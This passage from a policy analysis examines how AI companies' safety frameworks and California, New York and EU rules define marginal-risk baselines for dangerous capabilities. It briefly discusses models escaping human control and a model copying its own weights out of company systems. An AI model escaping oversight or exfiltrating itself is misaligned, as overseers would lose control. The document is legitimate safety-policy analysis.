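These changes matter less for weapons than for automated AI research, because Anthropic's commitment to its ASL-3 protections doesn't depend on what competitors do. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, but it would have had that freedom anyway, and the clarification doesn't commit it to pausing.

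Anthropic added requirements for comparisons with rivals. If it finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because other systems pose that risk anyway, it must explain this in its regular Risk Report. The report must cover how rivals' capabilities and safeguards compare, how the comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. These rules make the reasoning easier to see, but they don't set a minimum level of safeguards relative to the rival's.

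### Whether competitors' conduct prompted the change

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the pausing developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, and it repeated that statement in the July 2026 version. Anthropic did not say that a competitor had weakened its safeguards.

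In its February announcement, Anthropic cited not only the ambiguous test results mentioned earlier but also a political climate opposed to regulation and future requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It referred to a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so the change was mostly about safeguards it expected to need later.

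PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors' speed is a broader reason than the one in the old footnote, which would not have applied to a competitor moving very fast with excellent safeguards.

On AI safety forums, one supporter who had pushed for the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. The supporter accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic replied that Anthropic could have written the commitment as conditional if it had been so all along, and that changing it from unconditional to conditional was a massive change. Version 2.2 gives each of them some support, because it used "might"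 for revising the policy if others did not make similar commitments, but "will" for the promise to pause.

If OpenAI uses its clause, there should be a public record, because it has promised to acknowledge doing so. When it considers rivals in ordinary release decisions, it may not leave a record. OpenAI used related reasoning when it released gpt-oss, but it had rated that model below High, so it did not need an exception from its safeguards.

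In August 2026 OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards, even though it expected rivals to reach the same capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company strengthened its monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development and paused some training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at the time of preparing for similar developments outside the company.

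### The case for adjusting to a rival

Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models, and 100 people want to use one for an attack. Each has a 30% chance of succeeding with either model and a 5% chance with neither. Half start with A's model and half with B's, which has no safeguards. If everyone A blocks moves to B, about 30 attacks will succeed whether A blocks nobody or everybody, so A's safeguards prevent no attacks.

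A's safeguards still have drawbacks. A refuses some legitimate biologists, who may also move to B. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the safeguards make A's products slower or more expensive, B, the less careful company, gains customers, money and influence over the technology. A could instead spend the resources on research or defences that would help against attacks using either model. On these assumptions, keeping the safeguards could make the world slightly less safe.

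This is a serious argument, even if A is neither greedy nor careless. But it requires A to know what B's model can do, how well B protects it, and where blocked attackers go. Williams and colleagues treat these as three steps a company would have to get right, and note that the companies' frameworks do not explain how the companies would carry them out.

### Establishing what the rival's model can do

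Companies have trouble assessing even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company may have only model cards, research papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Williams and colleagues worry about false positives, where a company overestimates a rival's model and uses that estimate to justify lowering its own safeguards. Testing each other's models, as companies have sometimes done, would help.

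When a company is unsure about its own model, assuming that the model is dangerous leads to more protection, but making the same assumption about a rival's model brings the company closer to being allowed weaker safeguards. If a rival rated its model High as a precaution, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, that rating is therefore poor evidence that weaker safeguards are justified.

### Establishing how well the rival protects it

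The main danger at this step is that a company underestimates a rival's safeguards. Companies keep some protections secret for competitive or security reasons, and outsiders can't detect all of them by talking to the model. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a competitor's reliably. Commercial pressure gives a company further reasons to overrate its own protections and underrate everyone else's.

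OpenAI uses "public evidence" in its ordinary release decisions, so it could underestimate the safeguards of a rival that says little about them.

Both steps are much easier for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and users can remove their protections. A company could therefore make a more convincing case by pointing to an open-weight release than by pointing to a closed competitor.

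### Showing that total risk would not rise

The invented attackers all moved from A to B, which requires them to know about B's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose instead that only 60% of the people A blocks move to B, and the rest try without a model. The last column of the table shows how this changes the number of successful attacks.

| Share of attackers A blocks | Successes if all blocked attackers move to B | Successes if 60% move |
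|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 30 | 29 |
| 0% | 30 | 30 |

If A relaxed its safeguards from 90% to 20%, it would still be more protective than B, as OpenAI's clause requires. But successful attacks would rise from 25.5 to 29, or about 14%. Nobody outside the company could say whether that increase is "meaningful". Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to define "meaningful", then work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, within that limit.

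The reasoning is even weaker for harms that don't involve an attacker choosing between tools. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If A lowers its safeguards, its users become exposed to these accidents, as B's already are.

Loss of control is the clearest case against copying a rival's weaker safeguards. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double the probability. If *n* models each have an independent chance *p* of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is about 2% for two models and 9.6% for ten. The models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. If the companies use similar technology and share the same flaw, the chances are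 not independent, and each additional model adds less risk than the formula suggests.

OpenAI's clause applies equally to every danger the company tracks, including AI self-improvement. The clause's condition on overall risk should prevent its worst uses, but a clause limited to misuse would be easier to justify.

### The race to the bottom

Even companies that got all three steps right could weaken safety standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues argue that when a company measures risk relative to competitors, the least responsible one effectively sets the baseline. If one company abandons a safeguard, several others could reduce theirs at about the same time to stay competitive. Unlike the gradual accumulation of risk described in the previous section, this can happen suddenly and needs only one company to start it.

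A mistake could also start this cycle. Suppose A wrongly concludes that B has weak safeguards, and lowers its own. B then correctly observes that A's safeguards are weak, and lowers its own. A's original belief is now true, and both companies can point to evidence for what they did. OpenAI's promises to announce any change and share information would make the mistake easier to catch, provided that B replied before lowering its safeguards.

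Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Similar reasoning does occur in biological research, where officials may see little added risk in one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already have. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which limits the risks any of them can take.

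There are also commercial reasons to keep stronger safeguards. Companies known for safety may attract customers and staff, and may be better prepared for later regulation. A company that recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and then weakens it would struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

The calculation with A and B also leaves out A's influence on other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. If that is right, a company's safeguards can reduce risk by changing what its rivals do, even when attackers can switch freely between models, and lowering the safeguards would lose that benefit.

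### The argument on the forums

A critic on the same forums objected to marginal risk as a principle, using the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If the laboratory learned that another one was just as careless, the critic argued, nobody would think this made its own conduct acceptable. The critic saw no reason to treat AI companies differently.

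Two careless laboratories create nearly twice the risk of one, and so do two models that might escape control. But a second, equally helpful chatbot does not double a determined attacker's chance of success. The critic's example is therefore a strong objection to relaxing protections against loss of control, and a weaker one to relaxing protections against misuse.

One reply was that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying that others would do the same harm anyway, and that people build it because they believe their own involvement improves the chances of a good outcome. The critic answered that the objection was to how institutions use marginal risk, not to any individual's motives. The companies' clauses support the critic on this point, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both written the comparison with other companies into their rules as a possible reason to accept more risk. But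 Anthropic also requires its report to discuss the benefits of going ahead, which is closer to the reasoning in the reply.

The critic also complained more broadly that marginal risk discourages cooperation, when companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. Replying to a commenter's calculation, the critic suggested that the difficulty of cooperating may depend on the size of the danger. If one project alone had an 80% chance of killing everyone, even its own developers would have reason to stop. Each company would then prefer to hold back as long as the others did, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If the danger to each company is smaller and the reward for going ahead is large, each may do better by continuing whatever the others do, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

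Anthropic's commitment to match competitors that all have strong safeguards suits a stag hunt, where companies want to hold back and mainly need evidence that the others are doing so. A conditional promise helps to provide that evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a competitor would still gain by weakening its safeguards after Anthropic had delayed, and Anthropic's commitment to delay would then no longer apply, so an outside authority would have to enforce the safeguards. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems and whether their arguments are adequate.

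## Which baselines do laws and official codes use?

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that must comply with its AI Act. These documents contain comparisons in their definitions of the risks companies must assess and in their exemptions from particular duties, but none sets the baseline a company must use in its capability thresholds.

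### Federal guidance in 2024 and 2025

The first official American documents on the subject relied on marginal risk. NTIA's July 2024 report on open-weight models compared them with closed models and other existing technology. The same month NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on managing misuse of powerful models. Its second draft, from January 2025, emphasised marginal risk more. Both agencies were acting on an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither document was binding, and NIST does not appear to have finalised its guidance.

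NTIA's baseline was post-AI because it counted closed models among the alternatives. That suited its question of whether publishing a model's weights is more dangerous than offering the same model through a company's servers. The comparison could not show whether the capability was dangerous in both forms.

The NIST institute behind the draft guidance became CAISI in 2025, and its tests of models such as Kimi K3 compare them with other models. States moved ahead with legislation. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts. The group's June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower law.

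### California's exclusion for public information

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's online archive of AI legislation includes the full text as *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, define capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the assessment with each new frontier model.

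A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the incident must involve the model "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing one. This part of the definition depends on how good the help is, not on what the user could have done without it.

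SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. That definition has no minimum size, so it covers small chatbots and open-weight models as well as the frontier models that the law regulates. If DeepSeek R1 is the only other place to find a piece of information, the exclusion doesn't apply. A developer therefore has to compare its model's information with web pages, books and papers, which amounts to a pre-AI baseline.

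California's baseline is only approximately pre-AI. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is probably not a foundation model, so its published output could count as an existing source. The baseline also has no cutoff date, so it changes as new sources are published. A manual that a biologist publishes in 2027 counts as soon as it is public, whereas OpenAI's 2021 baseline would exclude it. Applying California's baseline therefore doesn't require reconstructing an old version of the internet.

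AI-written web pages are harder to classify. Suppose someone posts an open-weight model's answer to a question on a public forum, and a new frontier model later gives the same answer. The forum is not a foundation model, but the information came from one. If the post counts toward the baseline, developers could gradually end up with a post-AI baseline as more chatbot output appears on the web. To exclude such posts, they would have to find out who or what wrote each page.

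Legislators added the exclusion after the committee had first approved the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee's description of the change mentions only "a publicly available source", which could include an open-weight model, but under the enacted wording an open-weight model does not count as such a source.

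### What the exclusion leaves open about hands-on help

SB 53 excludes public information, but the danger it describes is assistance. In a harmless example, a novice whose cell culture has died uploads a photograph, and the model identifies the likely cause and suggests what to change. The answer may rely entirely on general facts found in textbooks and still include a diagnosis of that particular culture, which no textbook contains.

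A developer could argue that a model's answer is still only information, all of it public. One could reply that a textbook doesn't offer that information "in a substantially similar form", because it can't answer questions. The second reading seems more natural, because the exclusion would otherwise remove much of the expert-level assistance that the definition is meant to cover. But SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance" or "substantially similar form".

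A model that gathers scattered facts raises a similar problem. If forty papers each contain one step of a procedure and a model puts the steps in order, each step is public but the finished procedure may not be. A developer would exclude the whole answer if it checked each fact separately, but might exclude none of it if it checked the answer as a whole. The exclusion applies most clearly when the model repeats a single document. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found no uplift on the problem for which all their novices had the published paper.

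The exclusion covers only information that the model outputs, not work it carries out for the user, such as ordering supplies or running software.

The answers to these questions would determine which risks a company must address, but not which baseline it must use. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define their thresholds, but lets them choose the definitions. A company could therefore count open-weight models as existing tools, as Microsoft does, and still comply. Partly for this reason, the committee's analysis describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach".

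SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to ignore the baseline it chose, because breaking its own framework can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't specify whether a new baseline is a material change, so it's unclear whether Anthropic had to explain why it dropped the 2023 comparison in February 2026.

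### New York's matching definition

New York's legislature passed its law in 2025 and then replaced it. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusion for public information. The law firm Morrison Foerster also concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the definitions are the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

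New York may settle the open questions sooner. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and, from 2028, must report every year on any changes it recommends to the law. California's Department of Technology must also review definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is not required to review the definitions of "foundation model" and "catastrophic risk", which together create the baseline.

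### The EU's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act compares AI models with each other. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This post-AI comparison doesn't measure marginal risk, because a model that equals its best rival meets the test even if it adds nothing to what attackers can do.

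The definition works less well for older models. As the most advanced models improve, an unchanged model could stop matching them and fall outside the definition, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The Act limits this effect by presuming systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code want the Commission to move away from the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to consider other measures and to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. That would spare smaller companies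 a heavy burden, but it would also exempt a model a year behind the frontier, even if a novice could do serious harm with it.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Among other risks, signatories must always assess the risk that a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry" for someone seeking a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Code does not specify a baseline for this comparison, so signatories choose their own here too.

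### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets a company do less work on a new model if the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". It makes this judgement separately for each systemic risk. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
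- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as similarly safe if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and no known difference in its design or safeguards would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk.

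The company must still assess such a model, but it doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give them access after release. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't need a new report every six months.

This is a post-AI baseline, but not every available model counts. The reference model must be acceptably safe, so a dangerous model doesn't qualify just because people are using it. The condition about knowledge also excludes most rivals' closed models. The Code assumes a company knows enough about its own models, and about other companies' models only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. For most companies, the reference will therefore be one of their own earlier models. This avoids the guesswork about competitors that makes OpenAI's marginal-risk clause hard to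 apply.

"Minor" gains could add up over several releases, because a similarly safe model can presumably become the reference for the next one once it has been through the full process. The Code partly addresses this problem by giving a company six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped if the original reference loses its status. But this depends on someone noticing that the first model in the series was less safe than it seemed.

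### The security exemption for models behind the open-weight frontier

The Code also requires companies to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning resembles Google DeepMind's example about stolen weights.

The exemption covers only models that are "inferior" to the best open-weight model, so a developer must still protect a model that is exactly as capable. The Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as one that is worse at biology but better at hacking. Unlike the rules on similarly safe models, the exemption doesn't require a separate comparison for each risk.

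The exemption uses a moving baseline. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, as Epoch AI estimated for general capability in 2026, a typical new closed model would qualify after about four months. Its developer could then stop applying the Code's security measures to it, although the model would be no less dangerous.

The argument about theft doesn't cover everything the exemption removes, because the same commitment includes measures against sabotage and against a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. When a better open-weight model exists, a stolen copy is less valuable to a thief, but a model that escapes human control can still do harm.

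### One model under each text

In the earlier invented example, 10% of novices succeed at a stand-in task with search engines and 37% with the best open-weight model. Suppose a large company builds a closed model with which 37% also succeed, so it adds 27 percentage points over search engines and nothing over the open-weight model. The company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model and will sell it in the United States and the EU. Most of the 27 points come from expert-level troubleshooting that no website offers.

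| Text | What the model is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 approach | Existing models and other technology | Little or no added risk |
| SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | Probably a catastrophic risk, which the company must assess and summarise in public |
| RAISE Act | The same sources | The same result from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models, with a presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
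| EU Code, reduced duties | A safe reference model | No reduction, unless the open-weight model qualifies as a reference |
| EU Code, security | The best downloadable model | Not exempt, because the models are equal |

The open-weight model would probably not qualify as a reference model under the EU Code. Its weights are public, but the company may not know how the developer trained it. The model also raises novices' success from 10% to 37%, so it may pose an unacceptable risk.

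The results under state law don't prevent the company from releasing its model. If its own framework counts open-weight models as existing tools, the company can report that the model is below its threshold. The wording matters because both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Claiming "no meaningful uplift" without stating the baseline could mislead readers who assume the comparison is with a search engine, although both laws exempt statements that a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

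The developer of the open-weight model might have no duties under either state law if it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Two models that help novices equally would then face different rules because one took more computing power to train. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

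Small changes to the facts would affect the EU Code and SB 53 differently. If someone released a slightly better open-weight model, the closed model would become exempt from the EU Code's security commitment, but its position under SB 53 would stay the same. If a biologist instead published a manual that 37% of novices used successfully, the EU exemption would be unaffected, because a manual is not a model. Under SB 53, the company could then exclude from its assessment whatever its model only repeats from the manual, but probably not the model's help with troubleshooting.
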